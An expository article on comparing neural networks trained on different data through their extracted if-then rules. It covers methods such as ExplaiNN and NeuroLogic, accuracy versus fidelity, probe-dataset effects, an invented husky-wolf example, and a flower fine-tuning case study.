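# Comparing Neural Networks Trained on Different Datasets by the Rules Extracted from Them

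## What it means to compare networks by their extracted rules

Rule extraction produces if-then statements that describe or imitate a trained neural network. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and dates the first method to 1988. Most of this work aims to make a single network understandable, but the rules can also be used to compare networks. If two networks trained on different data yield different rules, the difference may show how the data shaped each network's decisions, or it may have another cause. Few studies have compared networks this way, and most of them concern image classifiers.

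### Networks, activations and rules

A classification network takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one class from a fixed list, its label set. It consists of layers of simple units, the neurons, and each neuron produces one number for a given input, its activation. The first layer holds the input. The last usually has one neuron per class, and the class whose neuron has the highest activation is the network's answer. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the arithmetic for the layers after the first. Neuron i multiplies each activation aⱼ that reaches it by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the results together with a constant θᵢ, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

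aᵢ = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + θᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights and constants, little by little, to reduce the network's errors on its training dataset.

Many image networks begin with convolutional layers, whose feature detectors are called kernels or filters. A kernel responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, wherever it occurs in the image, so its output is a grid of numbers. Rule-extraction methods commonly condense that grid into one number that measures how strongly the kernel responded overall.

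For a very small network, exact rules can be worked out by hand. Craven's example has five inputs, x₁ to x₅, each either 0 or 1, and one output neuron y that switches on when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 is greater than zero. Three rules cover every case in which it does:

- x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ → y
- x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅ → y
- x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅ → y

Under the rule with x₁, x₂ and NOT x₅, the neuron always switches on, because the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, x₃ can only raise it, and x₄ has no effect. Without NOT x₅, the sum could fall to −3, so the shorter rule would be false. But n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ rules of this kind, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Methods for image networks therefore use approximate rules, usually built from neurons or kernels instead of pixels.

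Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with a method called ERIC. A kernel counts as true for an image when its response exceeds its average over the training images, and as false otherwise. From a network that sorts faces into male and female they obtained, among others, this rule:

¬QE ∧ ¬DD ∧ LC → female

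QE, DD and LC are arbitrary names for three kernels. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Each kernel name, with or without its "not", is a literal. The rule is precise, but it means nothing to a human reader until someone finds out what the kernels detect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a related system that attaches object names to kernels by comparing the regions where they respond with hand-labelled objects. It turns numbered kernels into rules such as "a picture is a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink".

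Some rules run in the opposite direction, from classes to neurons. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) introduced ExplaiNN, a method that searches recorded activations for rules of the form X → Y. In its first step, the head X holds classes and the tail Y holds neurons in the last hidden layer. Such a rule means that the neurons in Y are usually active together when the class is one of those in X. A rule with two or more classes in its head is a shared-class rule, and it suggests which classes a network handles with the same internal features. These rules describe activity inside the network and do not by themselves assign a class to a new photograph.

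### Three families of extraction

Surveys sort extraction methods by how much of the network they use.

Pedagogical methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. They run examples through the network, record its outputs, and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to those outputs. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits the approach to Craven and Shavlik in 1994 and its name to Andrews and colleagues in 1995.

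Decompositional methods derive rules from a network's internal workings. The classic version extracts rules for each hidden and output neuron, then chains them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. ERIC is a decompositional method, and ExplaiNN is one in spirit, though it only describes how layers act together. These methods now extend beyond convolutional networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from thresholds on hidden neurons at any chosen layer and applies them to a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

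Eclectic methods mix the two. They examine the internal neurons but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs.

Pedagogical rules can show that two networks answer differently, but they contain no internal features, so they cannot show that one network uses the same neurons for two classes. Decompositional rules can show this, but they identify neurons by number, and neuron 40 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 40 in another that started from different random weights. A comparison therefore has to rely on the classes in the rules or on what the neurons respond to.

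### Accuracy and fidelity

The accuracy of a set of rules is the share of inputs for which the rules give the correct class. Their fidelity is the share for which they give the same class as the network, correct or not.

A network classifies ten photographs, each of a husky or a wolf. It is right on photographs 1 to 8 and wrong on 9 and 10. Rule set P gives the same answers as the network except on photograph 1, which P gets wrong. Rule set Q is wrong on photographs 1 and 2 and right on the rest.

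| | Correct answers | Accuracy | Same answer as the network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8 of 10 | 80% | – | – |
| Rule set P | 7 of 10 | 70% | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Rule set Q | 8 of 10 | 80% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Q is exactly as accurate as the network but imitates it poorly, because the two make mistakes on different photographs. P shows better how the network behaves because it reproduces the network's mistakes.

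Published results show the same gap on a smaller scale. In the face example of Ngan and colleagues, the network was 93.0% accurate, and the extracted rules were 87.3% accurate with a fidelity of 91.1%. On one of the benchmarks that Geng and colleagues report, two extraction methods had the same accuracy, 84.6%, but different fidelity, 87.4% and 90.8%.

Older papers may use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the term because this usage is common in the literature. Even when fidelity means agreement with the network, it measures only whether the rules and the network give the same answers, not whether they reach those answers for the same reasons. This limit becomes serious when the rules are built from predictions alone.

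### What "different datasets" can mean

The phrase covers three separate things, and a study can vary one of them while appearing to vary another.

The obvious meaning of "different datasets" is different training datasets, so the networks learned their weights from different examples. A claim about the influence of data is meant to be about this difference.

The probe dataset can also differ. This is the set of examples that a researcher runs through a trained network to record its activations, and it need not be the training dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed that the explanation of a network can depend heavily on the probe dataset. They explained the same network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that they labelled with both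 collections, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. They suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different mixes of objects. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recounts a similar finding for the language model BERT, in which neurons that looked interpretable on one set of texts seemed to do something else on another.

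These studies labeled neurons with concepts and did not extract rules, but rules mined from activations depend on the probe dataset in the same way. If a researcher probes each of two networks with its own training images, the rules could differ even if the networks were identical. Using one probe dataset for both removes this problem, but the rules still depend on the images chosen. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes resampling the probe dataset and reporting a set of possible concepts for each neuron.

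Finally, the two networks' label sets can differ, and this determines what can be compared. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare activations in the intermediate layers. Both can be used when the label sets are identical. One can then run the same photographs through both networks, compare their outputs, and check which classes share a rule.

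When two networks' label sets only partly overlap, their rules can be compared directly only for the shared classes, and even a shared label may mean different things in each network. Ngan and colleagues trained one network to distinguish healthy chest X-rays from those showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and another to distinguish healthy X-rays from those showing COVID-19. "Healthy" means "not effusion" in the first network and "not COVID-19" in the second, so the rules for the healthy class could differ for that reason alone.

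When two networks share no classes, a rule for a class in one has no counterpart in the other. The remaining options are to compare what their neurons respond to, or how their activations relate to one another on a common set of images.

### An invented example: huskies, malamutes and wolves

In this made-up example, networks G and S both classify photographs as husky, malamute or wolf. G's training photographs show all three animals in mixed surroundings. In S's training photographs, the huskies and wolves mostly stand in snow and the malamutes mostly stand on grass. A researcher runs the same 300 new photographs, 100 of each animal, through both networks and extracts rules relating the classes to each network's last hidden layer.

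| Network G | Network S |
|---|---|
| {husky, malamute} → {g4, g11} | {husky, wolf} → {s3, s8} |
| {husky} → {g7} | {husky} → {s12} |
| {malamute} → {g2} | {wolf} → {s5} |
| {wolf} → {g9, g15} | {malamute} → {s1, s14} |

G uses two shared neurons for the sled dogs, the husky and the malamute, and separates them from the wolf. S uses two shared neurons for the husky and the wolf, and separates them from the malamute. Anyone who knows about the training photographs will be inclined to conclude that G learned what sled dogs look like, while S learned to detect snow because of its training data.

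Both halves of that story have real precedents. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Fischer and colleagues found separate rules for huskies only, malamutes only and both breeds. Artificial images that strongly activate the neurons shared by both breeds showed features typical of both, while the images for single breeds showed the husky's sharper head and the malamute's fluffier fur. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background.

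Still, the rules for S contain no reference to snow, and neurons s3 and s8 might respond to upright ears or grey fur instead. If most huskies and wolves among the 300 new photographs also stand in snow, we can't use the rules to distinguish these possibilities. If the backgrounds are evenly mixed, the snow explanation is unlikely, because a snow detector would also be active for malamutes in snow and would be inactive for a wolf on grass.

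### Three claims of rising strength

The tempting conclusion runs together three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The descriptive claim is that the rules fit the recorded activations. For S, this means that s3 and s8 are usually active together when the photograph shows a husky or a wolf. Counting is enough to check this. If both neurons are active in 170 of the 200 husky and wolf photographs and in 9 of the 100 malamute photographs, the rule describes those 300 photographs well.

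The reliance claim is that the network uses what the rules describe, so S would answer differently if s3 and s8 were silenced. The counts do not establish this, because the weights from s3 and s8 to the output neurons might be close to zero, or other neurons might carry the same information. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews research in which simple models could predict a property from a network's activations with high accuracy although the property was irrelevant to the task, and in which removing a property often left the network's predictions unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Whether two things occur together is a question on the lowest rung, and observation can answer it. Whether changing one would change the other is a question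 on the next rung, and observation alone cannot answer it. An intervention can, but only for the kind of change and the inputs that the researcher tried.

The dataset claim is that the difference between the training datasets caused the difference between the networks. Disabling neurons cannot establish this because it changes a trained network, not the data it was trained on. G and S also started from different random weights and saw their examples in a different order, so another network trained on G's photographs might have grouped the husky with the wolf too. Testing the claim requires varying the training dataset while keeping everything else as equal as possible, and repeating the training enough times to see how much the rules vary when the dataset stays the same. Showing that the data changed how the networks decide, and not merely which neurons are active together, also requires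 support for the reliance claim in both networks.

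## Rules mined from the activations of one network

ExplaiNN, the method of Fischer and colleagues, produces rules of the form shown in the husky example. Such rules also depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as the number of photographs in the probe dataset, and these choices matter when someone compares the rules of two networks.

### From activations to ones and zeros

ExplaiNN takes a trained network, a probe dataset and a choice of two layers. It runs every example through the network and records a 1 for each neuron in those layers whose activation is above zero and a 0 for each of the others. Zero is a natural threshold in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. Each example becomes one row of a table, with a column for each neuron.

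In the first step, one of the two layers is the output layer, so its columns are the classes. Each row has exactly one 1 in these columns because the network assigns each photograph to a single class. Fischer's doctoral dissertation, *more than the sum of its parts* (2022), which describes the method more fully, treats these columns as the network's predictions, so a husky that the network classifies as a wolf would count as a wolf.

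For network G of the invented example, three rows might look like this, with the original activations in brackets:

| Photograph | husky | malamute | wolf | g4 | g7 | g9 | g11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (3.1) | 1 (0.2) | 0 (0) | 1 (2.4) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (2.7) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1.9) | 0 (0) |

A rule applies to a row if the row matches the head, and it holds if the row also matches the tail. The rule {husky, malamute} → {g4, g11} applies to photographs 1 and 2. It holds for photograph 1, but g11 is off for photograph 2, so whether it holds there depends on how much noise the rule tolerates.

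After the first step, ExplaiNN moves back one layer. The groups of neurons that were the tails become the heads of new rules, whose tails are in the preceding layer. Repeating this gives a chain of rules from a class back to the kernels of a convolutional layer.

### Rules as a way to shorten the table

Rule miners that keep every frequent or statistically significant rule can return millions of them even for a small table, and most are redundant. Fischer and colleagues instead use the minimum description length principle. They look for the set of rules that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the rules and then describe the table exactly using them. A rule is included only if it shortens the description of the table by more bits than it takes to state the rule.

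The total length for a table D and a set of rules M is

L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

In slightly simplified notation, the cost of the table once the receiver has the rules is

L(D | M) = Σᵣ log₂ C(aᵣ, hᵣ) + Σᵢ log₂ C(n, uᵢ)

The first sum runs over the rules. Rule r applies to aᵣ rows and holds in hᵣ of them. The second sum runs over the items, which are the table's columns and can be classes or neurons. The table has n rows, and uᵢ is the number of rows in which item i occurs but no rule accounts for it. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k rows out of n, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one of them.

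The rules themselves cost

L(M) = m·P(n) + N(number of rules) + Σᵣ [N(|X|) + N(|Y|) + names of the items in X and Y + P(aᵣ)]

Here m is the number of items. N is a standard code for whole numbers, which takes 1.52 bits for the number 1 and 2.52 bits for the number 2. P(n) is the number of bits used to encode a count between 0 and n, which is 3.72 for n = 100. The code for an item takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the item's share of all the ones in the table, so common items have short codes.

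The supplement to *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example with a table of 100 rows and four items. A occurs in 40 rows, B in 35, C in 33 and D in 35. B and C both occur in 30 of the 40 rows with A, which suggests the rule A → BC.

| What the sender transmits | Bits without the rule | Bits with A → BC |
|---|---|---|
| Which 40 rows contain A | 93.47 | 93.47 |
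| In which 30 of those 40 rows B and C both occur | – | 29.66 |
| The remaining rows with B (35 without the rule, 5 with it) | 89.82 | 26.17 |
| The remaining rows with C (33 without the rule, 3 with it) | 87.93 | 17.30 |
| Which 35 rows contain D | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| The counts for the four items | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
| Total | 375.92 | 284.44 |

The rule takes 13.14 bits to describe and shortens the rest of the description by 104.62 bits, so the method keeps it. (The published sum omits the 1.52 bits that the formula includes for the number of rules. Adding them would bring the total to 285.96 bits.) If B and C had appeared with A only as often as chance predicts, in about 5 rows, the same rule would have lengthened the description to roughly 397 bits, and the method would have rejected it.

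Under this criterion, a network probed with fewer photographs per class can yield fewer rules although nothing inside it is different. The number of bits a rule saves grows with the number of rows, while the number needed to state it hardly changes. If the table were a tenth the size, with A in 4 of 10 rows, B in 4, C in 3, and all three together in 3, the association would be about as strong. But the rule would save 9.3 bits and take 11.9 to state, so it would not appear.

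### "Any of these classes", and some missing neurons

ExplaiNN builds on GRAB, an earlier rule miner from the same group, whose rules could join items only with "and". A rule whose head required both husky and malamute would never apply, because no row belongs to both classes. To find features that classes share, a miner needs rules whose heads mean "any of these classes".

The method gives each head a number, which is how many of the head's items a row must contain. A value of 1 means "any of these", and a value equal to the size of the head means "all of these". Heads made of classes always use 1. In later steps, where the heads are groups of neurons, any value in between is possible, so a rule can apply even when a few of the neurons are off.

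A rule's tail also has a minimum number of neurons that must be on. A rule with five neurons in its tail, for example, might count as holding when at least four are on. The sender must then correct the resulting errors, both in rows where the rule approximately holds and in rows where it applies but fails, and these corrections add bits to the message. ExplaiNN tries every possible minimum for each rule and keeps the one that gives the shortest total message.

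A shared-class rule can hold even if some photographs of the classes in its head do not turn on every neuron in its tail. It can also hold when some classes are stronger members of the group than others, because the code counts the rows for all the classes together.

### The greedy search and its two settings

Even ten classes and 64 neurons allow 2⁷⁴ combinations of head and tail, about 2 × 10²², from which the method has to choose a set of rules. Fischer and colleagues note that the search space lacks the mathematical properties that would permit an efficient exact search. ExplaiNN therefore uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time but is not guaranteed to find the shortest description.

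ExplaiNN starts with rules that have a single neuron in the tail. For each neuron, it lists the classes where the neuron is on in more than a fraction θ of the rows, from the highest fraction to the lowest. For example, if g4 is on in 95 of 100 husky photographs, 90 of 100 malamute photographs and 6 of 100 wolf photographs, and θ = 0.5, the list is husky, malamute. ExplaiNN then tries {husky} → g4 and {husky, malamute} → g4, and keeps the one that shortens the description more.

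It then merges rules. Two rules can merge if their heads differ by at most µ items. The new rule's head contains either all the items in the two heads or only those they share, and its tail combines both tails. Say g11 is on in 92 husky photographs but only 45 malamute photographs. With θ = 0.5, malamute is removed from g11's list, which leaves {husky} → g11. If µ is 0, this rule can't merge with {husky, malamute} → g4. If µ is 1, the search can try {husky, malamute} → {g4, g11}, and will adopt it if the description gets shorter. Merging continues until no merge shortens the description.

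The paper presents θ and µ as ways to save time. Setting θ to 0 and leaving µ unlimited gives the shortest descriptions but requires the largest search. But the two settings also determine which rules a reader sees. In the example above, µ determines whether one neuron or two appear common to both breeds. Comparing two networks therefore requires using the same θ and µ for both.

On ordinary hardware, the search took minutes for a small network and up to six hours for one trained on ImageNet. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, which is too many to inspect each one carefully. The published examples are a selection of these rules.

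### A test with planted rules

Nobody knows the true rules of a trained network, so Fischer and colleagues tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables in which they had planted rules. Each table had 10,000 rows and between 10 and 500 rules, with up to five items in each head and tail. A rule occurred in 2 to 8% of the rows, and its tail followed its head with a probability between 50 and 100%. The items in each head excluded one another, as classes do. They also added five irrelevant items and flipped 0.1% of the table's entries at random. ExplaiNN found most of the planted rules and reported few false ones and no redundant ones.

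In a second test, they planted 100 rules and flipped between 0.1 and 10% of the entries. Because each rule occurs in few rows, flipping 10% leaves the table with more noise than signal. They report that the method worked even when noise and signal were almost equal.

The two tests do not quite show that the method can find shared-class rules in noisy data. In the noise test, the items of a head occurred together, as neurons do, and heads that behave like classes appeared only in the test with 0.1% noise. In both tests, the method also found rules in a table built from rules, but the activations of a real network may have a different structure, with no sharp boundaries between groups of neurons.

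### Shared strokes in handwritten digits

The first real network was a small one for classifying the MNIST handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 40 kernels, and classified 99% of the test images correctly. Fischer and colleagues mined rules from the ten digit classes to individual positions in each kernel's output grid, so a rule's tail shows where on the image a kernel tends to be active.

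Some rules grouped digits that have a stroke in the same place. In one first-layer kernel, a group of positions at the top left belonged to a rule for both 4 and 9. In a second-layer kernel that responds to horizontal edges, the top strokes of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 activated the same positions. Another kernel was active around the digit instead of on it.

These findings are easy to check, since anyone can see that a 4 and a 9 may share a stroke at the top left. Two standard displays did not show them. A map of the average activation for each class mostly reproduced the digit, and the prototype for the first kernel looked like a maze.

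### Dogs, jackfruit and monkeys

For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues used the pretrained network VGG-S and mined rules that link its classes to groups of neurons in its last hidden layer. For each group, called the tail of a rule, they then made a prototype, an artificial image that strongly excites the whole group.

One rule linked seven dog breeds (Japanese spaniel, Pekinese, Shih-Tzu, Lhasa, Affenpinscher, pug and Brabançon griffon) to five neurons. The prototype for all five neurons together showed the flat, whiskered face that these breeds share, while prototypes for the individual neurons showed little that a person could name. This contrast is the paper's best argument for looking at groups of neurons. However, the paper describes the data behind this rule as coming from "all dog breed categories". If those data included no other animals, the rule cannot show whether the five neurons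 are equally active for a Persian cat.

The rules that separate huskies from malamutes, and the one that joins them, come from the same layer of the same network.

Rules can also divide a class. For the Great Dane, ExplaiNN found three rules with different tails, and their prototypes matched dogs with different coat colours and patterns. The ordinary prototype for the class mixed these into an image that was hard to interpret. Two networks could therefore group the same classes together but split a single class differently. A comparison limited to rules that classes share would miss this difference.

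Many of the other groupings are unsurprising. Seven neurons were associated with leopards, snow leopards and cheetahs, and another group with the tusks of elephants. Some groupings are stranger, such as the two neurons associated with both jackfruit and squirrel monkeys. According to the paper, the top of the monkey's head resembles the fruit in size, colour, shape and texture. Two more neurons were associated with fur coats and a mushroom, and three with two kinds of butterfly and the fly agaric, a mushroom with a dotted cap that is said to resemble the butterflies' wings.

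The jackfruit may be a real discovery about what the network responds to, or it may be a coincidence. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make almost half a million pairs, and the strange pairings rest on two or three neurons each, so some unrelated classes will share that many by chance. A person who already knows the pair can usually find some resemblance. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in the network it examined, similar classes did not necessarily have similar patterns of activation, and classes seemed to share strongly active regions arbitrarily. A shared-class rule is therefore evidence that the classes share neurons, but it does not establish that they look alike.

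Fischer and colleagues used chains of rules through several layers to make a claim about the training data. For a group of nine breeds, including the borzoi and the saluki, the prototypes in two successive layers showed animals from the side, and groups of kernels responded to what looked like paws, legs and the line of a back. The researchers called this a sign of overfitting, since side-on photographs of dogs are common in the training data. The explanation is plausible and testable, but they had no network trained on dogs seen from the front to compare with.

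### Lost strength, prototypes and use

What all these rules establish is that certain neurons are regularly on together when the network sees certain classes in the probe dataset.

The on/off table discards how strongly a neuron responds. In the three rows for network G, g7's activation of 0.2 and g4's activation of 3.1 both become a 1. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may use the lost information. The loss matters most for shared neurons. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided each neuron's activations into ranges and looked for the concepts that went with each range. Of 128 neurons inspected by hand, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges. If a neuron responds weakly to jackfruit and strongly to squirrel monkeys, a rule could therefore group the two even though the next layer treats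 the two levels of activation very differently.

A person gives a rule its meaning by looking at a prototype, and the authors concede that there is "room for interpretation". For example, in 2021 they wrote that the prototypes for the class totem pole "clearly resemble" the carved ornaments of such poles, but Fischer dropped "clearly" when repeating the sentence in the dissertation a year later. The authors report no test in which people described the prototypes without knowing the classes. The quality of the images also varies with the network and the technique. For GoogLeNet, a second ImageNet network, the rules again joined similar classes, such as four curly-haired dog breeds, but the prototypes were harder to read, which the authors attributed to the method of making them. Sharper prototypes therefore do not necessarily mean that a network's features are clearer.

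Finally, neurons can be active together without contributing to the prediction. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) observes that most work on activation patterns finds statistical correlations between patterns and inputs, and argues for first identifying the essential neurons and then verifying that the prediction depends on them. Fischer and colleagues went beyond mining and took a step in this direction by cutting connections that their rules identified.

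### Later methods that lead to a single class

Most later methods extract rules that predict an output from neuron activations, so a researcher can measure the rules' accuracy and fidelity. The drawback is that each rule normally predicts only one class.

INSIDE-GNN is a close relative of ExplaiNN for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, also treat a unit as on when its activation exceeds zero. They look for sets of units that are on together in graphs with the same predicted class. A rule scores well if its units are unlikely to be on together given the earlier rules, and it loses points for every unit it contains. The method recalculates this likelihood after each rule, so a rule that repeats an earlier one gains little. The networks in the study have only two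 classes, so the rules cannot show what a group of classes has in common.

NeuroLogic, from Geng and colleagues, builds on the neural activation patterns of *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), which are pairs of neuron sets, one set on and the other off. NeuroLogic replaces the fixed line at zero with a threshold that it fits for each neuron and class. For a class c and a threshold t it computes

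purity(t) = (share of examples of c with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other examples with activation < t)

A perfect detector scores 2, and a useless one scores about 1. The method searches for the threshold with the highest purity, ranks the neurons for each class and keeps the top few. It then records which of these neurons are on for each example of the class. Each distinct combination becomes an "and" clause, and joining the clauses with "or" gives the rule. A decision tree then prunes the rule.

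This selection penalizes features that classes share. At a threshold of zero, neuron g4 from the earlier example has a purity for husky of 0.95 + 104/200 = 1.47, because the 90 malamutes that turn it on count as errors. A neuron that is on for 90 huskies and 10 of the other 200 animals scores 1.85 and ranks higher. With 1,000 classes, sharing a neuron with one other class barely lowers its purity, but each rule still names a single class, so a reader would have to notice the same neuron in two rules to see that the classes share it.

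NeuroLogic's strength is that it works on large networks. Geng and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a Transformer with six layers and about 66 million weights, fine-tuned to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules from the first layer labelled 39% of the tweets correctly, while rules from the sixth reached 80.58%, against 80.59% for the network itself. Equal accuracy does not prove high fidelity, but clauses with about five neurons each captured most of what the network could do. To find out what the neurons respond to, Geng and colleagues masked words and checked whether a clause switched off. For sadness, the main rule in the early layers depended largely on words like "the" and "of", and in the last layers on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". This is stronger evidence than a prototype, because it tests how changing the input affects the clause. The method would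 also suit a comparison of two language models, because the words are the same even if the neurons differ.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that records a layer's activations, as on/off values or as numbers, and trains a decision tree to predict some property of the network's output from them. The tree selects the neurons and thresholds. Each path to a leaf whose training examples all have the same outcome becomes a rule. The tool checks the rule on new examples and can pass it to a solver, a program that tries to prove that the rule holds for every input within set bounds. ExplaiNN offers nothing comparable, since its rules describe only the examples in the table.

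The rules that are easiest to prove are the least informative. On a digit network, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule sets limits only on the final layer of ten neurons, one per digit, so it reveals little about internal features. A rule for the digit 2 used 15 on/off conditions in the hidden layer before the final one. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the rest. Of the new images that matched this rule, 95% were correctly classified 2s, but the rule covered only 18% of the 2s, so describing the whole class takes many such rules.

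Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They used fewer than 500 images of cars and trucks, with 263,168 activations for each. One rule predicted CLIP's correct answers and another predicted its mistakes. Both were right every time on the training images, but on new images the first was right 67% of the time and the second 36%. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can separate the training images perfectly by chance. Any comparison between large networks that relies on a small probe dataset has the same risk.

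Prophecy can express a shared feature because the user can train the tree to predict any property of the output, such as "husky or malamute". But the user has to think of the pair beforehand, while ExplaiNN finds the pairs itself. The tree might also put all huskies in one leaf and all malamutes in another. Only a single path that covers many examples of both would show that the breeds share neurons.

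Some recent work gives up general rules for certainty about individual cases. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) starts from one input and records which neurons are on. This record helps a solver find a region in which the network provably assigns every input to the same class. In this use, the guarantee concerns only one class and the surroundings of one example.

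### Kernels shared between classes

*Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) finds features shared between classes by comparing rules that each end in a class. The method first uses a heat map to find the patches of each image that mattered most for the network's prediction. For each patch, it lists the 5, 10 or 25 kernels in the last convolutional layer with the strongest total response, and adds the predicted class. It then searches for sets of kernels that appear in more than half of the lists for a class. It labels a set class-specific if it turns up for only one class and class-shared if it turns up for several.

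Choosing kernels by rank keeps a faint response from counting as much as a strong one, but it lists the same number of kernels for every patch, even if none of them responded much. Starting from important patches ties the patterns more closely to the prediction than ExplaiNN's table does, although it makes them depend on the accuracy of the heat map.

Meynen and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. In ResNet50, kernels 1583 and 1634 formed a shared set for huskies, malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. Both networks also produced odd groupings. One set of kernels in ResNet50 was associated mostly with images of fish but also with ambulances, and one in VGG16 grouped artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees. Meynen and colleagues interpret the VGG16 grouping as a sign of similar patterns on dissimilar objects, an explanation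 that is plausible for artichokes and pineapples but less so for fish and ambulances.

They also switched off the kernels that their rules linked to each class, about ten at a time, and measured the accuracy for that class. Average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 45.7% in VGG16 and from 76.1% to 68.6% in ResNet50, while switching off ten random kernels made almost no difference. So both networks rely on many of these kernels, VGG16 more heavily. The test is weaker evidence about sharing, because they did not report whether switching off one shared pair harmed all the classes that share it.

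This method and ExplaiNN both found features common to huskies and malamutes, using different networks and algorithms, so that grouping is unlikely to be an artefact of one network or algorithm. But all of the networks were trained on ImageNet, so their agreement can't show whether other training photographs would have led to other groups. Fischer and colleagues came closer to addressing that question with a version of VGG-S further trained on photographs of flowers.

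## The same network before and after fine-tuning on new data

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network's weights and adjusts them on new examples. Neuron 40 of the fine-tuned copy therefore began as neuron 40 of the original, so a researcher can run the same photograph through both networks and compare the two activations. Neurons with the same number don't correspond in this way when networks start from different random weights, so a fine-tuned copy is the easiest case for studying what new data changed.

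Pairing neurons by position can mislead, because fine-tuning can change what a neuron detects. Enough training could turn a beak detector into a petal detector. If the new data have new classes, the network also needs a new output layer. The two networks' rules will then have different classes in their heads, so only the tails can be compared. The fine-tuned network has also learned from both datasets, so a comparison shows the effect of adding the second dataset to the first, not of replacing one with the other.

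### Flowers in a network trained on ImageNet

Fischer and colleagues compared VGG-S, the ImageNet network in which they had found the rules for huskies and malamutes, with a copy fine-tuned on Oxford Flowers, a set of about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The fine-tuned copy came from a public collection of models. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the flowers are common in the United Kingdom, each kind has 40 to 258 photographs, and several kinds look very similar.

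The researchers ran ExplaiNN on both networks to mine rules between the output layer and the last hidden layer. Their published comparison starts from the fine-tuned network's rules. For each selected rule, they made one prototype from the neurons in its tail in that network and another from the same neurons in the original network, then placed both beside photographs of the flower.

The prototypes from the fine-tuned network emphasised the colour and shape of the flower. Those from the original network had almost the same shapes and patterns, but less intense colours. Some prototypes from both networks contained animal-like parts, such as eyes or beaks.

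Fischer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly resulted in "routing information differently" and did not teach the network to detect new features. On this account, the original network already had neurons that responded to the right petals and colours, and fine-tuning connected them to the names of flowers. The detectors for eyes and beaks fit this explanation well, because training on flowers alone would be unlikely to produce them.

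The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, adds that the original network never had to classify these flowers and had probably not seen them in ImageNet. That may be true of the flowers shown, but not of all of Oxford Flowers. Both datasets have an artichoke class, and ImageNet has a daisy class, while Oxford Flowers includes the oxeye daisy.

### Rerouted, or barely changed?

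The evidence for rerouting is one pair of networks and a selection of prototypes that the researchers judged by eye. The paper, its supplement and the dissertation do not report how many pairs of prototypes looked alike, and they give no measure of overlap between the two networks. The supplement calls the similarity a "strong indication" that the information was already in the original network. A year later, Fischer wrote in the dissertation that it "might be an indication", but kept the same conclusion about routing.

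Part of that conclusion had to be true, because classifying the 102 kinds of flower required a new output layer, and therefore new connections from the last hidden layer to the outputs. It is still unclear how much the hidden neurons changed and whether they needed to.

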